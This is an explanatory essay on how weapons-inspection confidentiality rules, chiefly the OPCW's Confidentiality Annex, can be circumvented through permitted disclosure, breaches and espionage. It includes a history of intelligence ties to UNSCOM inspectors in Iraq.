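# How governments get past the confidentiality rules of international weapons inspectors

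## What inspectors know and why governments want it

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states comply with a weapons agreement. Its inspectors read what governments report about their weapons, factories and materials, visit the sites, and tell the member states what they found. They learn military and commercial secrets this way, which they promise to protect. Governments have sometimes obtained these secrets anyway, through exceptions in the rules, demands for the inspectors' files, intelligence officers on the staff, and spying.

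Most of this history involves four bodies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons and took effect on 29 April 1997. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors and answers to a Director-General. It has 193 member states, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of security agreements meant to inform rules for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and the model for the OPCW, inspects civilian nuclear material and plants. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards, its word for these checks, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. The other two bodies, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, belonged to the United Nations and dealt only with Iraq.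 UNSCOM began looking for banned weapons there in 1991, after the Gulf War, and the UN set up UNMOVIC to replace it in 1999.

### From declaration to report

The cycle starts when each State Party (a state bound by the treaty) submits a declaration, a formal report of its relevant weapons, plants, materials or activities. Britain's government gathers the data for its declarations from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Whether a plant is then subject to inspection depends on what it makes and how much. The CWC lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial use that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. For these, the UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons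 Convention* (2016), puts the inspection threshold at 10 kilograms, one tonne or ten tonnes a year, depending on the chemical. Makers of ordinary organic chemicals are also covered, with a threshold of 200 tonnes, because their equipment could make more dangerous chemicals.

Staff in The Hague pick a site from a confidential long-term schedule. The inspection team studies earlier declarations and inspection reports and drafts a plan, and the Director-General signs its mandate, according to the American Chemical Society. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice. Government officials meet the inspectors at the airport, check their passports and equipment against the mandate, and stay with them until they leave the country.

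At the plant, the company briefs the team for up to three hours. The briefing matters because declarations do not describe manufacturing processes and the inspectors arrive knowing almost nothing about the place. They may then tour the site, including control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and sometimes the security office. Next they do a "mass balance", checking that everything the plant made or bought equals everything it used, sold, threw away, lost or still has in stock. A gap could mean that someone diverted chemicals to a weapon. For this check they read production logs, import and export records, invoices and delivery notes, going back three years at a Schedule 2 plant. Occasionally they also ask for samples.

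Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the team drafts its findings, and the government and the company check the draft for mistakes and business secrets. Officials make sure that the inspectors have wiped their hard drives and take no papers without the plant's consent. A final report follows about two weeks later. If the records contain discrepancies, or the team could not enter buildings it needed to see, the report may record an "uncertainty". The UK government warns firms that this is very rare and very damaging, since it suggests to every other member that the country may be breaking the treaty.

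Nuclear inspection works similarly. According to *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the American non-profit NTI, the state reports its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors then verify the report and compare each plant with its declared design.

### The secrets they pick up on the way

The information that the OPCW regards as most sensitive in its Policy on Confidentiality (2017) includes process flow diagrams, photographs and plans of the site, the exact settings of a chemical process, the results of sample analysis, and detailed lists of customers with the quantities each one bought. A rival firm would pay for nearly all of it. The process settings would give the firm most of the recipe, and it could use the customer list to find buyers.

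An intelligence service could use the same file for other purposes. The OPCW's *Schedule 2 PIB Guidelines*, which cover the briefing at the start of a visit, ask plants to describe their fences, cameras and patrols, and the British guide suggests handing over organisation charts that show each key person's role. The security details could help somebody plan a raid, and the charts could help somebody find a source to recruit. A customs service looking for sanctions-breakers would check the purchase records for suppliers' names. Some of the inspected sites are not civilian. Two of the five OPCW inspections in Britain in 2025 took place at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, where one facility handles Schedule 1 chemicals (the class that includes nerve agents) and another stores and destroys old chemical weapons.

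Inspectors' plans are also secret, because a government that knew which of its plants was next on the schedule would have time to hide evidence of violations.

Plants do not have to show inspectors everything. Under what the treaty calls managed access, a company may cover equipment, log off its computers, black out parts of documents, or let the team choose one filing cabinet at random instead of reading them all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, written for American firms, also lists planning the visitors' route so that it never passes the sensitive machine. In Singapore, officials act as go-betweens for the inspectors and the plant's staff, partly to protect the plant's information, according to Singapore Customs' *OPCW Inspection Process*. The British guide tells firms to use such measures sparingly, because covering too much makes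 a site look as if it has something to hide.

Much of the most sensitive material also never reaches The Hague. The OPCW notes that in most inspections the plant can keep its diagrams and customer lists on the premises and show them only during the visit. The inspectors have therefore seen more than the files at headquarters contain, and an outsider who wants the rest has to get it from them.

### The bargain

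The OPCW's policy sets out the official reason for governments to let inspectors in. States disclose enough to show that they are complying, and in return they get credible assurance that their secrets will stay safe. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors offer similar terms. *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, the model for the IAEA's agreements with states, commits the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and, as a general rule, not to pass what it learns to other states.

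But the other states also have to be satisfied, or they have no reason to give up their own weapons. An assurance from the OPCW would not be enough, so the treaty's secrecy rules, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, entitle every member to see the others' declarations. A declaration is also not always reliable by itself. The OPCW (2026) reported in April that only 7 of the 26 issues identified in Syria's declarations since 2014 had been resolved. The rest involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared, and over 100 locations may have played a part in the programme, so neighbouring states would want details.

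The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned this tension into a model. State B could arm in secret, and state A wants to catch it. Let τ be the chance, in any one period, that A detects B's cheating. Below some minimum, τ_min, cheating is worth B's while and A will not trust a deal. Opening more sites raises τ, but it also shows A other things, such as where B's defences are thin, and so raises what A could gain by attacking or out-arming B. Beyond some maximum, τ_max, A does better by exploiting what it has seen than by keeping its word, and B, foreseeing this, keeps the doors shut. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if

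τ_min ≤ τ_max.

If inspectors' access revealed only whether a state was cheating, the states in the model would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Some historical evidence supports this. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspection of its forces partly because visitors would discover how low its stocks had run, which its First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons work. The same office guarded Saddam while the United States was backing plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq was protecting its regime and had no weapons to conceal, and that the inspections therefore never reassured anyone enough to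 prevent the 2003 war.

In the model, the state that monitors is also the state that might attack. An international inspectorate separates these roles, at least on paper. Its inspectors see the plant, while the rival learns only what it needs to judge compliance. If the promise of confidentiality holds, states can admit more intrusive inspections at less risk, and τ_max rises. Coe and Vaynman name the use of a third party as one thing that should ease the trade-off. If states stop believing the promise, τ_max falls again, whether or not anyone has leaked.

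The OPCW holds that disclosure and secrecy are "not necessarily in conflict", whereas Coe and Vaynman think the conflict is common enough to explain a large part of the world's failures to limit arms. The two views can be reconciled, because the conflict depends on the site. At a privately run fertiliser works, the facts inspectors need are separate from the ones the firm needs to protect, and a few shrouds are enough to hide the latter, but in a palace or a missile factory they are often the same facts. Better instruments do not settle the matter either, since *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that information which helps to monitor an agreement can also give the monitoring state a military advantage.

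Under the bargain, every member guards its own secrets and may learn those of others. A government that covers its own machines during an inspection may also read its neighbour's declaration, and its nationals may be on the team that visits the neighbour. It wants strict secrecy for its own plants and generous disclosure about everybody else's, and it can argue for both in good faith. This conflict may be worse in treaties with many members. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements on a scale of 100 and found that treaties among many states get weaker checks than treaties between two, even for equally dangerous weapons. The American-Russian START I treaty scored highest, at 58.69. The paper credits political symmetry, meaning that each superpower had the same reasons and the same means to demand rigour from the other. Another,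 simpler cause may be that each state in a two-party treaty knows exactly who will read its secrets, which no state knows in a treaty with 193 members. Iraq was not part of the bargain, since the Security Council imposed the inspections on it after it lost a war.

### Permitted disclosure, breach and covert collection

Protected information can reach a government by three routes, which an invented country, Ruritania, will illustrate.

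- Permitted disclosure is release that the rules themselves allow: the OPCW sends Ruritania's yearly declaration to a hostile neighbour, because the neighbour is a member.
- A breach is release against the rules, by staff or by a state: an inspector home from Ruritania emails a plant's customer list to a friend in the trade ministry.
- Covert collection is spying on or through the verification body: a foreign service hides a microphone in the inspectors' hotel and listens to them talk about the plant.

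Of these examples, only the inspector's disclosure is a breach of confidentiality in law. The OPCW defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure of its information to a person, government or private body, regardless of intention or consequences. The inspector signed a secrecy agreement and violated it. The neighbour that receives the declaration has done nothing wrong so far, even if it dislikes Ruritania. But the treaty lets it use the document only for treaty purposes, so giving the contents to its bomber crews would be a breach. The eavesdroppers with the microphone never promised the inspectors anything, and a member state's duty of secrecy covers only what it "receives in confidence from the Organisation", not a stolen conversation. They may well be breaking the criminal law of the country where the hotel stands, but that is separate from the confidentiality rules.

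The categories partly overlap. An inspector who secretly works for an intelligence service is collecting covertly and also commits a breach with every report home. Careless staff can violate their duties even if nothing leaks, because the OPCW's policy counts mishandling that creates a clear risk of disclosure. The distinctions will seem minor to Ruritania if its site plan gets out in any of these ways. A count of proven breaches alone would therefore miss much of what inspected states fear.

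### The claim to be tested

Critics argue that inspectors' promises of confidentiality tend to fail once a powerful government wants the information badly enough. Testing that claim requires a definition of failure. A promise has failed if the information reached a government that was not entitled to it, if someone used it for a purpose other than checking the agreement, or if the inspected state stopped cooperating because it no longer believed its secrets were safe.

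None of these is easy to establish. Entitlement depends on the wording of the rules, which powerful states help to write. Purpose is even harder, because a government that uses an inspector's notes to pick bombing targets is unlikely to say so. A halt in cooperation is visible, but its cause may not be, because a state that is cheating also has reason to complain about spying. Outsiders can also wrongly conclude that a state is cheating, as American officials did when they took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons that did not exist.

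Whether something "tends" to happen also depends on how many inspections there are. *Lessons learned from the CWC* (2020), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists 208 OPCW industry inspections in 2010 and 241 a year from 2014 to 2019. Its figures add up to 2,311 over the decade. A handful of scandals among that many inspections would not amount to a tendency, although one scandal at the wrong site can do more harm than many uneventful inspections can repair. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero says all five of Britain's inspections in 2025 ended without incident or unresolved issues. Successful spying would have left the same record, so a lack of complaints is weaker evidence that secrets stayed safe than it seems.

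## The secrecy rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1984 to 1997

Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated most of the wording of the OPCW's confidentiality rules between 1984, when they began working from a shared draft called the "rolling text", and 1992. In 1984 the United States also proposed that inspectors be allowed to enter suspicious sites at short notice, with no right of refusal. This gave the owners of such sites a reason to consider what inspectors would see.

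*The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that by 1991 negotiators widely believed the treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement. Chemical companies feared for their business secrets. Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle and met the negotiators regularly, but CEFIC, the European chemical industry federation, wanted to limit one proposed type of inspection to Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to protect its members' secrets.

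Defence ministries had more to fear from what are now called challenge inspections, in which one member can have inspectors sent to a site in another member's territory, including a military base. Some developing countries cited national security as a reason to resist them, and by 1991 the American administration was also leaning towards a limited right of refusal. Britain had held four trial inspections at military sites, with access to areas chosen at random, and concluded that inspectors could work effectively even at sites where it stored nuclear weapons.

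The IAEA was the obvious precedent, and it had a good record of keeping secrets. Greco found few cases of alleged misconduct by its staff, none of them very significant. The main complaint was that the IAEA told governments too little about the spread of nuclear weapons, and told them too late. This criticism of its secrecy helps to explain why the negotiators did not simply copy its rules.

In 1989 France proposed gathering the secrecy rules into a single annex. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) records an opposing view that such details belonged in the future organisation's internal regulations. It also contains a draft of the annex, with square brackets around the passages still in dispute a year before the talks ended. The finished Confidentiality Annex has 23 paragraphs. A commission of signatory states then wrote a much longer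 rulebook, the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality, which the first conference of members adopted in May 1997. Members have amended it since, most recently in 2017, but have kept its structure.

### Who decides what is secret

Under the annex, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could damage that state or the working of the treaty. Greco thought this two-part test essential, but noticed that the draft did not mention the companies whose secrets were at stake. The final annex does not give them a say either, so a firm that wants its data kept secret has to persuade its own government to declare it confidential.

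Confidential information gets one of three labels. "OPCW Restricted" is for information whose disclosure would harm a state, a company or the treaty. "OPCW Protected" is for information whose disclosure may cause them substantial damage, and "OPCW Highly Protected" is for information whose disclosure would cause them serious damage. Inspection reports and inspection plans are usually Protected, and samples are usually Highly Protected. A state that submits a yearly declaration can choose any of the three labels for it. Nobody can lower that label without the state's written consent, and it lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date. If inspectors learn something sensitive that nobody has labelled, they must treat it as Highly Protected.

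Within the Technical Secretariat, access to files depends on the "need to know", and rank alone does not entitle anyone to see them. Each job description specifies what an employee may see, and a manager must give written permission, case by case, for access to Highly Protected material. The filing system records who had access to a document and when. An employee normally needs a senior colleague's consent to copy a Highly Protected document. The Director-General settles doubtful cases.

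A state also learns who will read its data. The Secretariat must notify it at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about its territory. For inspectors, the notice proposing them for the job serves the same purpose. The notice gives a government time to complain if it suspects, say, that a new analyst works for a rival's intelligence service. However, the annex requires only notice and gives the government no veto over office staff. In 1991 the notice requirement was still in brackets in the draft, which meant that negotiators had not yet agreed on it.

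OPCW employees take an oath. The organisation's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules* forbid them to seek or accept instructions from any government, and require them to tell the Director-General promptly if one tries to make them disloyal. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement, and how well they have protected information counts in their appraisals.

During inspections, the annex lets the host take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect its secrets, provided that it still demonstrates compliance. This is the legal basis for the shrouds and blacked-out documents that companies use. The OPCW policy also counts dust and chemical traces as information, since a speck on an inspector's sleeve could reveal what a plant makes. Inspectors may therefore have to change their clothes, leave personal belongings outside, or leave behind equipment that they cannot clean. If they pick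 up secrets unrelated to the treaty, they must return them or destroy them under the host's supervision.

If the inspection team still maintains, after full consultation, that a fact bears on compliance, the host may not object to including it in the preliminary findings. Otherwise, a state could keep any damaging fact out of the findings by calling it a trade secret.

### What happens after a breach

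The Director-General must open an investigation if a member alleges a breach or there are reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has violated the rules. If a preliminary review finds a case to answer, the Director-General can suspend the suspect or cut off their access to files. The investigation produces a full report for the people and states directly involved, and a sanitised one that any member may request. If it takes more than three months, the states involved get a progress report.

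Serving employees face the usual disciplinary measures. Former employees face milder penalties: a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or the loss of financial entitlements such as money from its provident fund. OPCW staff are also immune from national courts for what they did in their work. The Director-General may waive this immunity, but only if an individual is responsible for a serious breach that has caused somebody damage. Even after a waiver, a country with jurisdiction has to bring the case.

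Disputes between a member and the OPCW go to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. It has twenty members, four from each of the treaty's five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. They first try to mediate. If mediation fails, they write a report with non-binding recommendations. The Commission can make a binding ruling only between two states that have both agreed to one. India had reservations about the Commission's rules while they were being drafted, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995).

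The design is weak here because the Director-General runs the office that may have lost the secret, investigates the loss, and decides on the punishment. A dissatisfied state can appeal to the Commission, but the Commission's recommendations are not binding. The system is even weaker when one government has leaked another's data and no OPCW employee was at fault. The Director-General may then raise the matter with the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, but the remedies are mostly diplomatic.

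### The exits in the text

Five provisions allow protected information to leave the OPCW, or weaken the promise of confidentiality once the information has left, without anyone breaking a rule. Most of them serve a legitimate purpose.

The widest exception to the secrecy rules is paragraph 2(b), under which the Secretariat "routinely" provides each member's initial and annual declarations to the other members. Members wanted to check on one another instead of relying on the OPCW's assurance. In 1991 the draft paragraph already had no brackets, which mark disputed text, apparently because few negotiators doubted that it was necessary.

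The labels do not restrict this sharing. A draft classification system that Greco described in 1991 sorted information by audience: the public, the member states, the Secretariat alone, and information that must never leave the inspected plant. Under that system, a high enough category would have kept a document away from foreign governments. In the final policy, the labels determine how carefully people must handle a document, but the treaty determines who receives it, so a declaration marked Highly Protected goes to the same recipients as it would with a lower label. The policy adds that a state "cannot prevent" this distribution, and that the Secretariat needs no further internal approval for it.

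Paragraph 2(b) covers declarations and general reports on the results of verification, but not the full report on each plant, so other governments see much more of what a company wrote than of what the inspectors saw. The inspectors' reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the Secretariat must, if necessary, put them into less sensitive form before showing them to anyone other than the inspected state. A government that wants more information for a particular purpose, such as clearing up a suspicion, generally needs the Director-General's approval and the consent of the state concerned.

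The provision is vaguer about who in a foreign government may read the declarations, allowing distribution to government bodies and authorised people "concerned with the operation of the Convention". A foreign ministry clearly qualifies. An intelligence agency that assesses other countries' chemical weapons could also make a good case, since the declarations are meant for judging compliance. Its analysts may use them only in connection with the treaty, but they would still know a plant's location if another department asked them for a list of targets.

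Paragraph 2(c) bans, with three exceptions, what the OPCW calls "release", meaning disclosure beyond the organisation and its members' governments, for example to the United Nations. The OPCW may publish general information on how the treaty is working, release anything with the consent of the state concerned, and release classified information through procedures that keep strictly to "the needs of this Convention". The last exception exists because the OPCW has no army and cannot impose sanctions itself. In a grave case it refers the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and it could hardly do so if the accused state could block the release of the evidence.

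The Director-General drafts a proposal, removes any information the recipient does not need, and asks the state concerned for its written consent. The members then decide through the Executive Council or the full conference, and can attach conditions. For instance, they may let the recipient see a document only on a screen during a meeting, or require its return after a set period. The recipient must also be able to protect the information.

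The OPCW policy requires the Director-General to obtain the state's consent to a release, but bars the state from withholding consent to avoid its obligations under the treaty. The policy does not specify who decides whether a refusal is an evasion. That decision would probably fall to the members voting on the release, so the protection would depend on the accused state's support among them. If its government were unpopular, a sufficient majority could interpret "the needs of this Convention" to suit their own interests.

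Another gap is in how long the duty of secrecy lasts. Paragraph 7 requires staff to keep confidential information secret even after they leave, and sets no limit, but the individual secrecy agreement under paragraph 9 covers only their employment and the five years afterwards. The agreement gives the OPCW a signed personal commitment, which it can consider using in legal action. The 1991 draft already contained the five-year period and noted that the issue needed further consideration, but gave no reason for the figure. Presumably many industrial secrets lose their value with age, and chemists might hesitate to become inspectors if a contract restricted them for the rest of their careers.

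The duty of silence continues after five years, but it becomes harder to enforce. An inspector who leaves at 40 is free of the signed agreement at 45 and may then work in the chemical industry for perhaps another twenty years. Describing a competitor's process to a new employer would still violate the staff regulations and the annex, and the Director-General could still waive immunity. But a ban on future work at the OPCW is unlikely to deter somebody who left long ago. The location of a bunker may also stay useful to an enemy for far longer than five years.

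Paragraph 4 covers the governments that receive the information. They must protect it according to its label and, if asked, explain how they handle it. This part of the draft worried Greco most directly. He called the near-absence of duties for national authorities "an important gap", because all the information passes through them. The duty to explain was still in brackets at the time, so the final text is an improvement. Under the OPCW policy, a request may cover the names of the people who received the information. The policy also suggests that the Director-General could ask all members for regular reports.

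But the annex provides for no audit, so OPCW staff have no right under it to inspect how a foreign ministry stores its files. The policy describes the purpose of the explanations as "general reassurance", and accepts that practice will differ between countries. The rule is probably this mild because each government wanted to keep international officials out of its own registries and had secrecy laws it did not want to rewrite. When an OPCW employee opens a file, the date and time are recorded, but when a government official opens the same file at home, there is a record only if that government keeps one. Of the five provisions, this one seems the hardest to defend, because members could have agreed to at least occasional checks without weakening verification.

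Under paragraph 22, the OPCW is not liable for breaches committed by its staff. The sentence was in the 1991 draft without brackets, although a footnote said that negotiators should review the whole section after dealing with liability in general. The motive was probably financial, since members fund the OPCW and would have to pay any damages, and a stolen chemical process could be worth an enormous amount. A company would also have trouble proving that a rival had learned the process from an inspector and not from a former employee.

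The negotiators also backed away from the alternative, which was to make it easier to sue individual employees. They dropped a bracketed passage in the Conference on Disarmament draft that would have had the OPCW warn its staff that it was likely to waive their immunity from private suits, and another stating that staff "shall be held responsible" for breaking their secrecy agreements. The OPCW Preparatory Commission experts considered compensation again in 1995, found that nobody had made a new proposal, and recommended further study. They also left open how national courts should deal with an employee who had lost immunity, or with private people and companies that had breached confidentiality. The policy still leaves compensation to governments' own laws or to separate agreements. A firm ruined by a dishonest inspector would therefore have no claim against the OPCW under the annex. To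 recover its losses from the inspector, it would need a Director-General willing to waive immunity, a court with jurisdiction, and an inspector with enough money to pay.

### One plant's declaration

Marsh & Sons, a fictional British company, illustrates how these rules work together. It makes 20 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but is a Schedule 2 chemical because it can be converted to mustard gas in one step.

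Each year Marsh reports how much it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, as British law requires. The treaty binds only states, so Marsh owes the OPCW nothing directly. It enters the figures in a secure online database run by the UK National Authority, the government office responsible for the treaty (UK government, *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*). States must report past activities to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year (OPCW 2025). Forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 plants are due 60 days before the year begins, so the 2025 forecasts were due by 1 November 2024 (OPCW 2024).

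At this stage the National Authority decides how secret the figures are, ideally after asking Marsh. British law alone governs who else in the government may read them. Since the figures have not come from the OPCW, the Confidentiality Annex would not stop the tax office from reading them.

Under the OPCW's (2008) procedures, an accredited representative delivered a government's declaration by hand, by appointment, to room B.12 at the organisation's headquarters in The Hague. Two employees checked the representative's identity card and signed a receipt. The OPCW asked governments not to use e-mail, post, couriers or ordinary fax. It has since built an encrypted channel, the Secure Information Exchange System (SIX), because late declarations could delay its work, including the planning of inspections (OPCW, 2026). Britain sends all its declarations through SIX, but many states do not. The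 OPCW (2025) counted 126 registered users from 66 members, and 41 members had used the system to submit their declarations for 2023.

Once the declaration arrives, all the annex's rules apply to it. The Secretariat's staff are bound by the duty of silence, their secrecy agreements and the staff regulations. They may open the file only if their work requires it, and Britain has had 30 days' notice of who they are. They must, as far as possible, store the data under a code, so that anyone who sees it cannot tell directly that it refers to Marsh.

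Twice a year the Secretariat sends other member governments a "batch" of declarations with some details blacked out. The annex doesn't list what to remove. It requires the Secretariat to hide a plant's identity only as far as effective verification allows, because another government can hardly check on a plant it knows nothing about. For documents labelled Protected or Highly Protected, the Secretariat records the copies and who received them. In 2008 a national representative would generally have had to collect confidential papers in person. In May 2025 the OPCW changed the terms of SIX so that it could send members more types of classified information electronically, and opened the system to more users (OPCW 2025).

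If one copy goes to Ruritania, the Ruritanian government must protect it at least as well as its own secrets of similar sensitivity, and use it only for treaty purposes. The officials who read it have signed no agreement with the OPCW. Only their own country's law binds them personally, and their government is answerable for them. If one of them sells the batch to a rival of Marsh's, Ruritania has broken its obligations. The Director-General can investigate and ask for Ruritania's cooperation, and Ruritania must take appropriate legal action. Marsh has no standing, so it depends on the British government to complain on its behalf, which can happen only if someone in Britain finds out about the sale.

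### The chance that somebody leaks

How safe is a secret that so many governments share? The following calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the probabilities. Assume that the batch goes to all 192 other members, and that each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any given year. That is quite a good record for a government, equivalent to one leak every 200 years on average. Assume also that the chances are independent, so that a leak in one capital makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that at least one of them leaks during the year is then

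1 − 0.995^192 ≈ 0.62,

or about 62%. To bring it down to 5%, each government would have to leak only once in about 3,700 years.

The chance of at least one leak in a year depends heavily on the assumption that governments leak independently. Governments buy the same software and may suffer the same hack, and several may be tempted to leak in the same tense year. Suppose that nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, while in the tenth a flaw in a shared system gives every recipient a 5% chance of leaking. Each government's average is still 0.5% a year, but the chance of at least one leak in a randomly chosen year falls from 62% to about 10%. In the extreme case, in which either all of them leak or none do, it is 0.5%. The expected number of leaking governments is just under one a year in all three cases, because when leaks are correlated, fewer years have leaks but more governments leak in those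 years.

If only 66 governments took the batch, the number that had registered for SIX, the figure under the original assumptions would be 28%. Governments also differ in how careless they are and how interested they are in thiodiglycol. A realistic estimate would depend mostly on a few recipients with poor security or a strong motive, and no formula can identify them.

Redaction does not directly change the 62% chance that the batch leaks, but it could reduce the harm from a leak. The batch would not contain Marsh's recipe anyway, because declarations do not describe manufacturing processes, and with the right details blacked out it might not even contain Marsh's name. Fewer people would try to steal a less valuable batch, so the 0.5% might fall too. But if Marsh is the only British maker of thiodiglycol, anybody with a trade directory can work out the redacted name. A competent spy would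 also look first for the unredacted originals, which remain in London and The Hague.

The calculation also counts only leaks from a receiving government. If Britain mainly worries that Ruritania will learn about the plant, the probability of that is close to 100%, because the OPCW sends Ruritania a copy.

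## Intelligence officers on the inspection teams in Iraq, 1991 to 1999

UNSCOM worked under much looser rules than those diplomats were drafting in Geneva. The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles so that UNSCOM could destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, and had orders to tell the Iraqis nothing about their training or background. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996), a study by a former inspector, reports that UNSCOM also sent copies of Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments for comment. Iraq had left out a great deal, and some governments replied with intelligence about sites it had not declared.

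### An inspectorate on loan

UNSCOM received no money from the UN budget. It relied on donations, especially from the United States, until it began to receive a share of Iraq's oil revenue at the end of 1996. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, complained in a 1997 interview with Arms Control Today, *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*, that raising money and finding staff had taken up far too much of his time. UNSCOM started as a panel of 21 experts with no permanent staff, according to *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999). It later acquired a small headquarters in New York but still borrowed its inspectors from more than 40 countries, often for only two weeks at a time. These inspectors were seconded staff, people whom a government lends to an international body and often continues to pay.

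UNSCOM could hardly have found them anywhere else. Somebody who knows how to take apart a chemical warhead has usually worked for a defence ministry or a weapons laboratory, and people who interpret spy-plane photographs work for intelligence agencies. "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts," said Charles Duelfer, the American who was UNSCOM's deputy chairman. UNSCOM did not ask which part of a government its experts came from, and had no means of checking. (The OPCW would later employ people with intelligence backgrounds too.)

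The borrowed experts formally owed their loyalty to the UN, which told them not to take instructions from any government. According to *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), Ekeus said they had to sign a contract never to reveal their data to their governments or the public. But a few weeks after signing, an inspector was back at work for a ministry that wanted information about Iraq. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999), the most detailed of the *Washington Post* articles on the subject, reports that a high-ranking American official told reporters in January 1999 that the Americans on the teams had worked only for UNSCOM, but that "of course" they were debriefed afterwards. If the contract said what Ekeus described, every debriefing that covered inspection data breached it, though the official evidently saw nothing wrong with the practice.

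UNSCOM did keep one set of secrets from the United States, its largest donor. These were the names of Western companies that had sold Iraq much of its equipment. The companies' governments feared that the US Congress would punish the companies if their names came out. Ekeus promised the companies that he would not expose them, and told Arms Control Today that neither members of Congress nor the administration had ever talked him out of it. He had a strong incentive to keep his word, since the companies would otherwise have stopped talking to his investigators. Iraq could not pressure UNSCOM in the same way, because the Security Council had ordered Iraq to cooperate.

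### Satellite photographs and a satellite telephone

In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers kept a nuclear inspection team out of a military base for three days. Meanwhile, an American satellite photographed cranes lifting giant discs out of the sand and loading them onto trucks, which took them to a second base. Washington sent a coded message to the team's American leader, David Kay, who went to the second base and found the discs. They were calutrons, 40-ton magnets for enriching uranium, and the first solid proof that Iraq had been trying to build an atomic bomb. *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*, an August 1992 Los Angeles Times article, quotes Kay as saying that this kind of help "made this whole operation work".

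Three months later, Kay's team found documents on the bomb's design in a Baghdad office building, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in the car park for four days. While they were held there, the inspectors reported their findings by satellite telephone to the US State Department. The UN later apologised. The evidence for the direct reporting is unusually strong, because Ekeus confirmed that American team leaders had reported directly to Washington, and said that he had objected strongly and stopped it. The inspectors had an excuse, since they were prisoners and the United States was the country most likely to get them out, but they could have called for help without describing what they had found.

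Ekeus wanted UNSCOM to receive intelligence, and from September 1991 the United States lent it a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. UNSCOM told the Americans which places to photograph and received the developed film. It could keep these pictures, unlike the satellite photographs, which only the chairman's office and chief inspectors could see. However, UNSCOM had few people who could interpret the U-2 pictures.

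Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer whom Ekeus had hired in 1991, was unhappy with the CIA's analysis. With Ekeus's permission, he took the American U-2 photographs of Iraq to Israel, where intelligence officers told him what they knew about the buildings in exchange for seeing the pictures, according to Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary. Israel was probably the recipient Iraq would have objected to most, since Iraq had fired missiles at it during the Gulf War. But UNSCOM had approved the exchange, so the disclosure was permitted. Some American officials disliked it only because they were losing control of the information.

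### Scanners in backpacks

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan and explained how Iraq had been hiding its weapons work. The Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, both of which also protected Saddam, moved the evidence around. Ritter proposed that inspectors carry ordinary commercial scanners, supplied by Israel, to listen to the two organizations' radios. Ekeus approved the first of these "special collection missions" in 1996.

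Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors recorded coded conversations between Saddam's security units and delivered the tapes by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Some conversations were warnings that inspectors were coming, or orders to hide things. The transcripts always came back too late to catch anyone in the act, but UNSCOM learned from them how the concealment worked. American and UN officials confirmed the operation. Ekeus said he had told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also produce information on Saddam's whereabouts.

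UNSCOM had authorised the recordings but had little control over what happened to them. In September 1996 its chairman, Ekeus, complained in a memo to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three of the missions since January and "has been denied access to the data". The memo, quoted in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999), is the best single piece of evidence from these years, because Ekeus wrote it at the time and had no reason to invent the complaint. Ritter told Lynch that if his team came across anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". He may have done so, but three foreign intelligence services also had copies of the recordings, and he could not make them destroy those.

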